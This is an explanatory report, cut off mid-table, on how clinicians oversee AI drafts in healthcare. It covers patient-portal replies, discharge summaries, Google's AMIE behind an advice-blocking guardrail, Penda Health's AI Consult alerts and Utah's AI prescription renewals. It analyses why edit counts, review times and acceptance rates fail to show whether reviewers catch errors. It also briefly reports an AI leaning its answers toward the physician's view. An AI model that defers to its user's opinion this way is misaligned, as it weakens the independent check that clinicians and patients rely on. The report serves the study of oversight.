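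A reviewer could easily approve the dietary advice because nothing in it is obviously wrong. The draft fails to ask about pregnancy, and a reviewer would notice the omission only if they thought of pregnancy themselves. Listing the expected content in the prompt raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%, and the team's own training method raised it to 29%, so this gap is at least partly fixable.

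Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors need to edit less than 30% of the content. He does not foresee a portal that answers patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

### What use, edits and time leave out

Hospitals can easily measure how often staff use drafts, how much they edit them and how long they spend on them, but these figures don't show how often staff catch errors in the drafts. Guo and colleagues report that researchers commonly measure message length and the amount of editing, which don't show this either.

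When staff use few of the drafts, fewer errors can reach patients, but low use doesn't show that staff review drafts well. Suppose again that 20 in 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. If staff use 194 of the 1,000 and choose them without regard to quality, about four of those will contain a serious error. Reviewers who catch a third of these errors will still send between two and three. If staff reject flawed drafts more often than sound ones, they catch some errors that way, but the log records only that they wrote their own reply. They may have spotted a dangerous error, disliked the tone or never looked at the draft.

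Heavy editing is also a poor measure of how well a doctor reviewed a draft. The replies that Dartmouth clinicians sent averaged 55 words, so correcting the name of one medicine would change about 2% of a typical reply. Rewriting the reply in a friendlier tone could change most of it and leave the wrong medicine in place. For each flawed draft in Biro's simulation, several physicians made edits but left the error in. Errors also remain in discharge documents that physicians have edited and signed.

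Reply time is an ambiguous measure of how carefully clinicians review drafts. A fast reply, like a light edit, could mean that the draft was excellent or that the clinician read it carelessly. The longer delay before acting at the non-English hospital could mean that clinicians checked the drafts against the chart, or only that they had two texts to read instead of one. In New York, the whole time saving was 24 seconds, and one look at the patient's medicine list might take that long. A manager who wants to save more time will probably find that checking is the easiest step to cut.

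Doctors' own impressions do not show how well they catch errors. Many clinicians in the live pilots felt that drafts reduced their burden even where the measured time savings were inconsistent, and the physicians in the simulation rated the drafts highly after sending most of the errors. A hospital that does not want to plant errors could measure how many its doctors catch by having a second clinician independently check the same drafts against the record.

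### Automatic checks before the doctor reads

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at Stanford that looks for errors in a draft before the doctor sends it. The researchers began with a list of 59 specific errors, which an LLM helped compile from 1,000 real messages and a physician revised.

For each new draft, the tool looks for up to five similar past messages from patients to the same physician, department and specialty, along with the clinicians' replies. Matching messages this way seems wise, given how much the Dartmouth clinicians differed. An LLM then reads the new message, the draft, information from the record and the old replies, and decides whether the draft has an error. If so, it picks the type of error from the list and explains its choice.

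A physician with full access to the record reviewed 100 drafts and found 102 errors. Giving the tool the past replies raised the number of these errors it correctly identified from 30 to 59 and reduced its wrong identifications from 102 to 75.

Many of those false alarms were about wording or privacy, and the physician found no privacy errors. The tool flagged 36 of the 100 drafts for a clinical reasoning error, and the published totals imply that at least 29 of those 36 did contain one. A hospital could avoid many of the false alarms by showing doctors only the flags for clinical reasoning errors.

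Missed errors are the bigger problem. The physician found something wrong in 57 of the drafts, so at least 21 flawed drafts had no flag. The tool probably misses a larger share of flawed drafts in ordinary use, because the team chose the 100 to include equal numbers with and without a flag, while the tool flagged only 307 of the full set of 1,570, or about a fifth. Adjusting the sample to match that rate suggests, very roughly, that the tool would flag between 31% and 43% of flawed drafts in ordinary use. These figures depend on one physician's judgement of what counts as an error, and many of the errors were minor.

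Even so, a tool like this could help a reviewer who catches only a third of errors. If 1,000 drafts contained 20 serious errors, patients would receive eight or nine of them with the tool, instead of 13 without it. This assumes that the tool flags 31% to 43% of serious errors, and that doctors fix every error it flags and still catch a third of the rest.

If doctors read only the flagged drafts, nearly all of that gain would disappear, and patients would receive between 11 and 14. The breast-screening readers who overlooked unmarked cancers show that this could happen. An inbox that puts warnings on some drafts should therefore not mark the others as safe, and the hospital should measure how many errors its doctors catch in drafts without warnings.

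## Discharge documents in real use

Hospitals that use AI to draft discharge documents usually have a doctor sign each one, as they do with AI-drafted replies to patients. The simulation with drafted replies used planted errors and fictitious patients. A trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted on medRxiv in October 2026, tested how well doctors caught the AI's own errors in real children's discharge documents. The doctors caught most errors of one kind and missed most of another.

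### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 153 children who were being sent home. For one group, staff put together the discharge document from the usual templates. For the other, an LLM running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor could edit before signing. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

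The main outcome was how closely families' understanding of the visit matched the record at follow-up. The difference between the groups was −0.01, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.10, so there was no sign that the drafts helped or hurt. Nearly a quarter of the randomised children are missing from the analysis, which adds uncertainty that the range doesn't include.

Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records. That is reassuring, but 58 AI-assisted documents are too few to rule out rare harm. If 2% of such documents had a serious error, a sample of 58 would still contain none about 31% of the time.

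The most useful result concerns what the doctors corrected.

| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected | Left in the signed document | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Both | 44 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

The numbers are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. The same doctors were therefore fairly good at catching additions but weak at catching abbreviations, and the 55% average doesn't describe their performance on either. Neither detection rate covers omissions.

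Suppose a note about a child with stomach pain says "BS normal", meaning normal bowel sounds, and the draft expands this to "blood sugar normal". The family doctor may then believe that the hospital has checked for diabetes. The doctor reviewing the draft may notice an invented appointment because they know nothing about it, but miss this error because it looks like a normal finding where they expect one. That is only a guess at why the doctors missed so many wrong expansions, but it suggests a simple remedy. The software could show the original abbreviation beside each expansion, or leave any abbreviation with several meanings for the doctor to expand. If doctors then corrected 18 of the 22 wrong expansions, eight errors would remain instead of 20.

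### Comparing the draft, the signed version and the record

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, or 83%, but 16 wrong expansions stayed in the signed documents. If no draft had more than one, at least six were in drafts that a doctor had edited, because only ten drafts were unedited. A hospital that tracked only edits would probably still conclude that its doctors were reviewing carefully.

To find out what reviewers miss, a hospital needs the AI's draft, the signed version and the source record. Any two of them leave a gap:

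- The draft and the signed version show what the doctor changed, but not whether it was wrong.
- The draft and the record show the AI's errors, but not what the doctor did about them.
- The signed version and the record show which errors went out, but not whether the AI or the doctor made them.

The following made-up example puts all three side by side.

| Source record | AI draft | Signed version | Finding |
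|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up arranged | Neurology appointment in two weeks | Deleted | Invention caught |
| "BS normal" (bowel sounds) | Blood sugar normal | Blood sugar normal | Wrong detail missed |
| Allergic to penicillin | No mention of allergy | No mention of allergy | Omission missed |
| Ibuprofen every eight hours | Ibuprofen every eight hours | Ibuprofen every six hours | New error, or newer information |
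| Left the department well | Left the department well | Went home well | Change of style |

This doctor made three edits, but only one corrected an error. The detection rate is one in three, and the doctor may also have added a mistake.

The ibuprofen example shows a limit of the method. The doctor may have agreed on the new interval with the parents without writing it in the chart. In that case, the signed version is right and the chart is out of date. A clinician has to settle such cases, preferably one who did not sign the document but can ask the person who did. The hospital also has to save each draft before anyone edits it.

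Unlike planting errors, three-way comparison measures how reviewers handle the AI's real mistakes, without putting false information into a patient's document. But it requires far more reading. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, an auditor has to compare about 1,000 sets of documents to find 20 such drafts, which would take 167 hours at ten minutes per set. Three-way comparison therefore suits common errors such as abbreviations, while planting errors in practice documents suits rare and dangerous ones.

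### 1,294 summaries from London

A signed document with errors may still be better than what the hospital had before. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith et al., *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) compared 649 summaries written by clinicians with 645 written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The summaries covered stays at five London hospitals between September 2022 and September 2023.

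Each stay had one summary, either the AI's or the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries rated them without knowing which ones the AI had written, according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. The harm scores below are from Yesil's *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (2026).

| Rating | Clinician-written | AI-written |
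|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor or no changes | 70% | 92% |
| Potential harm of 3 or higher, clinical summary | 45.1% | 26.2% |
| Potential harm of 3 or higher, plans and requested actions | 51.5% | 26.8% |

The 92% is not the share of AI summaries that could have gone out unread. In the team's earlier test, Goldsmith asked doctors about each summary, "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" They said yes to eight of nine, but to five of those only with minor changes.

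A minor change can also be important. In the larger study, raters refused to sign 8% of the AI summaries, but 26.2% had a clinical summary with a high harm score. So at least 18% of the AI summaries scored high for potential harm but were still judged fit to sign with minor or no changes. In many of these cases, the raters may have thought that one small correction would remove the danger. A doctor who signed without making that correction would have released a potentially harmful summary.

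Retrospective rating is a good way to compare texts. The raters did not know who wrote each summary and could check it against the full record. The clinicians' summaries were the ones that patients and family doctors received, written under the usual pressure. Few live trials could include as many summaries.

But the method cannot show how a tired doctor at the end of a shift would treat the same AI draft, or whether any patient was harmed. The raters were reviewers too, so the study counts only the errors they noticed. If doctors find fluent text more convincing, as the work on automation bias suggests, the AI's scores may be too favorable.

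The comparison may also be unfair to the clinicians. A doctor who knew the patient might include something the family said that nobody had written down, and a rater with only the record might mark it as an error. The AI works from the record alone, so it could never be marked down for this. Half of the patients stayed three days or less, so the results provide little evidence about someone who spent six weeks in intensive care.

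### Would human writing be safer?

The London figures support an argument that requiring clinicians to write discharge summaries may be less safe than allowing AI drafts. If the ratings are right, 1,000 clinician-written summaries would include 451 with a high potential for harm in the clinical section, compared with 262 in 1,000 unedited AI drafts. On this measure, a hospital that banned AI drafts for safety would do worse than one whose doctors signed every draft without reading it.

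This is a good argument against a ban at those five hospitals, but it gives little reason to drop the review, since a reviewer who fixed half of the harmful drafts would lower the 262 to 131. A hospital with the staff to check AI drafts could also have human drafts checked, so a fair comparison would check both equally.

The result also doesn't hold everywhere. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a similar blinded test at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, which compared 292 pairs of summaries, each pair covering the same stay. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. The AI versions were more concise and about as correct, but less complete. At the University of California, San Francisco, a team led by Christopher Williams found AI and physician summaries comparable, according to Healthcare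 Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

The two studies seem to differ most in the quality of the human summaries. The AI's results in London and the Netherlands were fairly close (92% and 85%), while the clinicians' were 70% and 95.5%. The studies asked different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it means a hospital can't rely on another hospital's results. It has to rate its own doctors' summaries and the AI drafts by the same standard before it decides whether the drafts are a danger or an improvement.

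The paediatric trial is the only one of these studies that randomised live discharges. It found no seriously consequential discrepancy in either group, so it provides little evidence for or against the argument.

Review can also remove useful text. In a South Korean study described by JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians wrote 300 discharge notes by hand and 300 from AI drafts, all based on 50 cases. The AI-assisted notes scored higher than the manual ones for completeness, correctness, conciseness and usefulness, but lower for completeness than the unedited AI drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). The difference is small, and some of what the physicians cut may have been clutter. Even so, an audit should look for omissions the reviewer introduced as well as those the reviewer missed.

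### How much of a draft reaches the letter

In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) followed 21 residents and 4 physician assistants at a Dutch academic hospital for nine weeks. The staff generated 379 drafts during ordinary care. They copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could trace AI text in only 29.1% of the final letters.

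In roughly half of the cases where someone copied the text, the letter sent out contained no recognisable trace of it. The doctors may have rewritten it thoroughly, or pasted it in as a checklist and then deleted it. The 29.1% is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of letters that the AI influenced.

Of the users who answered the survey, 86.9% said the tool cut their documentation time and 91.3% wanted to keep using it. Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to measure accurately how long each summary takes.

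Some copied AI text can't be traced in the final letters, which makes audits harder. If a hospital discovers that its tool has been misreading an abbreviation for two months, it needs to find every letter that might be affected. Searching the final letters for AI text would miss many of them. A log of who opened or copied which draft would work much better.

### The dispute over an NHS tool

In Britain, doctors' organisations have asked for this kind of traceability, along with evidence that review works. Their requests concern a tool developed at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London and used there since August 2025. The tool runs on the NHS Federated Data Platform, a national hospital data system supplied by Palantir, and NHS England plans to offer the tool nationally.

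*Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (Digital Health News, March 2026) reported objections from the Royal College of GPs and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union. The college's chair, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, wanted an independent evaluation showing that such tools are at least as safe as current practice before any wider rollout. She wanted it to cover high-pressure settings and to be published in full by the NHS. The BMA had been told that a person would always sign off the document, but was still worried about the speed of the rollout.

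Many of these concerns had been raised at a meeting the previous September. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025) records that members feared the loss of clinically relevant information and cited BMA policy that AI-generated records should be clearly identifiable. The tool's team replied that the tool supports clinical judgement without replacing it, that several validation steps reduce the risk of losing information, and that the team was exploring ways to mark the AI's involvement.

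According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the team explained more fully in April 2026 that the AI drafts only the narrative part of the summary. Doctors still write the sections on medication changes, what they told the patient and when to seek help. That is a sensible use of risk tiers, but it doesn't make those sections safe by itself. In the London comparison, the clinicians' own text scored worst on plans and requested actions.

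The hospital also reported time savings of 30% to 40%, better summaries in a clinical performance study, and no safety issues in audits after discharge. The meeting minutes don't give the number of errors that doctors caught or missed. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* puts the time to write a summary at 15 to 30 minutes. At that rate, the savings would still leave doctors 9 to 21 minutes for each one, which should be enough for a real check.

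A representative of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data in England, worried that doctors would check less carefully as they grew used to the tool. The team accepted the risk and promised to audit samples over time and add controls when review times or editing patterns look unsafe. Those controls could catch a doctor who signs within seconds, but probably not the doctors in the paediatric trial, who edited most of their drafts and still left in most of the wrong abbreviations. The sample audits could catch those doctors if they include the original draft and the record as well as the signed summary.

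Nazem (2026), writing for a medical defence organisation in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, says that if an AI-drafted summary is wrong, accountability will rest with the clinician whose name is on it. A signature can establish who is accountable for an error, but it does not make the error easier to find.

The strongest reply to the critics came from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. According to NHS England, the regulator's representative argued that the greater risk is doctors using AI tools outside NHS control. A hospital that refuses an approved tool may end up with AI-written summaries anyway, with no saved drafts to audit. This is a reason to provide a tool, but the evidence the GPs asked for is still needed.

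Hyphen's *Why Palantir's role in the NHS terrifies my patients* (2026) mistakenly linked the tool to a study that found potentially harmful errors in summaries. Hyphen removed the passage in July because the study had examined a different tool.

According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026), the tool was live at Chelsea and Westminster at the end of April 2026 as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, with NHS England as its manufacturer. The data protection assessment was still unfinished that month. At the same time, Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) reported from a leaked memo that NHS England intended to speed up its plans for AI on the platform, including support for discharge.

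## A diagnostic chatbot whose advice waits for a doctor

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge summary can check it against a record that clinicians wrote. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews the patient, so the AI also gathers the record. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that may ask questions but must leave all individual medical advice to a doctor.

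### From interview to approved message

AMIE starts by asking about the patient's complaint, medical history and medicines. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart. It then summarizes what it has learned, invites corrections and tells the patient that a doctor will receive the transcript.

A second program, the guardrail, checks each reply before the patient sees it. It looks for a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, such as a test or a treatment. If a reply contains either, the guardrail can try up to three times to rewrite it. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE answered that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

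After the interview, AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing doctor sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side, and can edit the note and the message. The doctor then either sends the message, or rejects it and sends a standard message asking for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor doesn't have to be present while the chatbot interviews the patient, which makes scheduling easier but is dangerous in an emergency. In interviews after the study, overseeing doctors said the screen gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

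### Sixty scenarios with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented scenarios. Actors played each patient three times in text chats, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as AMIE and write the same documents. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing which of the three had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

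| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Interviews with definite individual advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct (graded by an LLM) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted by the overseeing doctor, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

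The guardrail may therefore have failed in six of the 60 interviews. At least one of these possible failures was mild, with AMIE telling a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. But only one person rated each interview, and when three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier dialogues, they agreed on only 80% of them. None of the 60 interviews had a definite failure, but with a sample that small, the true rate of definite failures could plausibly be as high as 6%.

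The comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. They had no training in this way of working, and doctors usually discuss possible diagnoses as they take a history. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how the clinicians perform in practice. Google's parent company funded the study and, according to the paper, employed its authors.

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, though part of that gap may reflect differences between the two studies. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

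### Accepted messages and good decisions

The overseeing doctors accepted 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, but the independent physicians approved of the final decision in only 30 cases. In 26 cases they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other four they thought the doctor had too little information to decide. A hospital that tracked only the acceptance rate would miss these disagreements.

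The doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four cases, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. They improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 10 to 12 cases per group. AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there was less room to improve them and more room to make them worse.

These findings don't justify letting AMIE send its messages unread. Many edits told the patient to seek more urgent care, which a score for diagnostic quality doesn't measure. Vedadi and colleagues also report that the doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up or misremembered. In one error that could have been serious, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. Anyone who reads the transcript can find that error, but judging a plan takes clinical skill, and skilled physicians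 often disagree. Because the study had no planted errors, it can't show how often doctors catch either kind of mistake.

### A physician watching every chat

Google and a Boston hospital then tried AMIE with real patients, under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint.

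A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to stop the chat if:

- anyone seemed at immediate risk of harm;
- the patient became very distressed by the interaction;
- the conversation could lead to clinical harm;
- the patient asked to end it.

After each chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The supervisors made remarks to three patients, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. They never had to stop any of the 100 chats, which is encouraging, though the true rate of stops could plausibly be up to about 4%.

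The study does not test whether holding advice for approval works, because AMIE told these patients about possible diagnoses before their clinician had seen them. The first diagnosis on its list matched the final one in 56% of cases, and one of the first three matched in 75%. AMIE was less accurate than it was with actors, which may partly reflect different grading, but real patients' accounts are also less orderly than scripted ones.

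The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either. This probably did little harm in Boston, where the clinician was about to see the patient anyway. In the version that holds advice for approval, a doctor who didn't read the transcript would have only AMIE's account of the patient.

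Live supervision also requires a physician for the whole chat, so it suits a trial better than routine care. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each of the chatbot's replies and can edit them or take over.

### What a review screen should contain

AMIE's screen has some features that could make a review credible, and a simpler screen for reports on patients with chronic diseases has others. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that puts each section of an AI-drafted report beside a chart of the data behind it, so a doctor can compare a sentence about rising blood pressure with the readings without opening another page.

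| Feature | Where it exists | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | AMIE's screen | Doctors corrected invented details, but the study had no group without the transcript |
| Evidence beside each claim | Charts on the chronic disease screen | Three physicians found information about as easily as in their usual practice |
| A required decision on each section | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues | None |
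| Enough time | Depends on staffing | The AMIE study measured review time but did not vary it |

Neither study shows that any single feature helps doctors catch more errors. There is still a strong case for giving doctors the transcript, because it is their only record of the patient's own words. Linking each sentence of the note to the matching lines of the transcript would make checking faster but would not reveal a symptom the note omits.

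AMIE's screen lets doctors edit each section but requires only one decision at the end. Requiring separate decisions on the diagnosis, the medicines and the follow-up would make it harder to overlook a section, but doctors could still approve all three carelessly.

### Alerts after the clinician writes

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, reverses the order, so the clinician writes first and the AI then comments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

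Each time a clinician finishes a main part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, AI Consult checks the record so far. A green tick means the check raised no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan unchanged.

Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier.

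From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The two groups handled 39,579 visits, compared with 39,849 in the paper's abstract. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions for the main period, which began in March.

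| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are useful improvements, but about half of the visits with AI Consult still had a treatment error. The ratings are also not very reliable, because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The raters judged written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters.

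Requiring a click did not by itself make clinicians act on alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Some alerts did not appear reliably in the early weeks. After Penda fixed the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool.

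Even when the last check of the treatment was green, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red.

### Errors and outcomes in Kenya

Patients treated with AI Consult were no more likely to say they felt better, and a later trial also found no clear benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes this trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance. Expert reviewers, however, rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group.

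The trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and in 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts considered only 284 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses justified, so clinicians must often have failed to fully follow good advice.

Clinicians also accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined records from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to request the AI's comments. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that the most common problem was an inappropriate medicine and that a follow-up review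 found no resulting harm to patients. However, risks in the clinician's first version disappeared completely from 118 records.

Penda's own team had found no unsafe advice in an earlier audit of 100 cases. At the rate the outside reviewers found, 100 cases would contain about eight harmful recommendations. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two groups probably had different standards for harm. A hospital should therefore have someone outside the project check at least some of the outputs.

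### Does it help to write first?

A doctor who has already chosen a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's answer and has to decide which is right if they differ. A doctor who starts from a plausible draft may never think of an alternative. Writing first could also help doctors catch omissions, because one who has already planned to ask about pregnancy will notice when the draft doesn't mention it.

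If the clinician stops paying attention, a patient of AMIE gets the AI's plan, while a patient at Penda gets the clinician's. Which order is then safer depends on whose plans are better. When the clinician writes first, the AI also depends on what the clinician asked and recorded. In three of the 12 safety reports during Penda's first study, AI Consult could not have helped because the necessary details were missing or the patient had left early.

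Penda's studies compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who had none, so they can't show whether it matters if clinicians see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. On difficult cases, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about nine percentage points higher.

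This is evidence against having physicians write first when the AI is good. The AI alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for physicians without it, so relying on the AI usually helped. But the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, and automation bias causes harm when the advice is wrong. A trial that isolated the effect would give both groups the same advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and vary only the point at which they saw it.

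Everett and colleagues also noticed a bias in the other direction. The AI's answers seemed to lean towards the physician's, even though they had told it to form its own view before considering the physician's answer. The simplest remedy is to have the AI commit to an answer before it receives the clinician's.

Writing first may not take much longer. In that trial it added an average of 57 seconds per case, which was not statistically significant. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) likewise found that asking readers of medical images for a provisional decision did not slow them down, although they considered the AI's advice less useful. With AMIE, the doctor could read the transcript and write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That would probably take longer than the current review, which is quick partly because the doctor reads AMIE's summary first.

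### Too much to review

Even a well-designed screen fails if too many cases arrive. Doctors overseeing AMIE found reading and editing its notes hard work, and many of their edits just shortened the notes. Penda had a similar problem with alerts because early versions showed a red pop-up whenever part of the history was missing. Penda relaxed that rule but kept the alert for missing vital signs.

A simpler screen may not reduce the work much. In a 24-case pilot, three physicians using the screen by Zhang and colleagues changed only about 8% of the text, but reported saving no time compared with writing the reports themselves. They still felt responsible for checking everything. The pilot relied on the physicians' own ratings of time saved, and three physicians are too few for a firm conclusion.

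The screen did help physicians see which patients to review first. It labels each case urgent, in need of attention or stable, and automatically marks a case urgent if the patient has missed an essential check, such as a daily blood pressure reading. The labels change the order of the queue without removing anyone from it, so a wrong label can only delay a review.

Zabolotnii and colleagues propose shortening the queue by having the stronger second model settle doubtful cases, so that people see only cases that are high-risk or still unresolved. They would also expand the AI's authority in steps, letting it first raise alerts, then make recommendations that people review, and finally take limited action on its own. The proposal has no trial data to support it, and all three authors are affiliated with the company healthPrecision.

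AMIE can't use the full version of this scheme if a doctor has to authorise every diagnosis. It could instead use the risk levels to decide how much of each case the doctor reviews. A doctor might read the whole transcript for a patient with chest pain, but only the summary and the patient's own words for one with a cold. This would be dangerous if the models mistook a chest pain case for a cold.

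Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest tracking the time per review, the share of outputs that reviewers change, and the share of cases they see that are critical. All three would look good even if the models wrongly cleared a dangerous case and the reviewer agreed. To detect such errors, a hospital would have to plant dangerous cases in the low-risk queue.

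## Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a system that is meant to renew prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them, whereas Google's AMIE may not give a patient individual advice until a doctor approves the advice. Doctronic, the company behind the Utah system, also runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its renewal service opened to Utah residents in January 2026 and costs $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

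State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules to let a company try something new, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

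### 192 medicines

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew any of 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the state and the company signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The list ranges from vitamin D and allergy tablets to antidepressants, birth control pills, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The AI may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

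The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The claim about monitoring is doubtful, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure medicine. Patients need blood tests to take either safely, as the physician Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

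### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The patient proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software matches the name on the label to the patient and looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records. If the dose or schedule there differs from the label, the case goes to a doctor.

The chatbot then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new illnesses, or takes other medicines. It also asks about any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. It must escalate a case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication, but the agreement doesn't give the thresholds for escalation.

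Patients can also trigger escalation by asking for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, can do so by sending it back. Escalated patients go to a doctor in Doctronic's own telehealth service, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### Who checks the renewals, and when

The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
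|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
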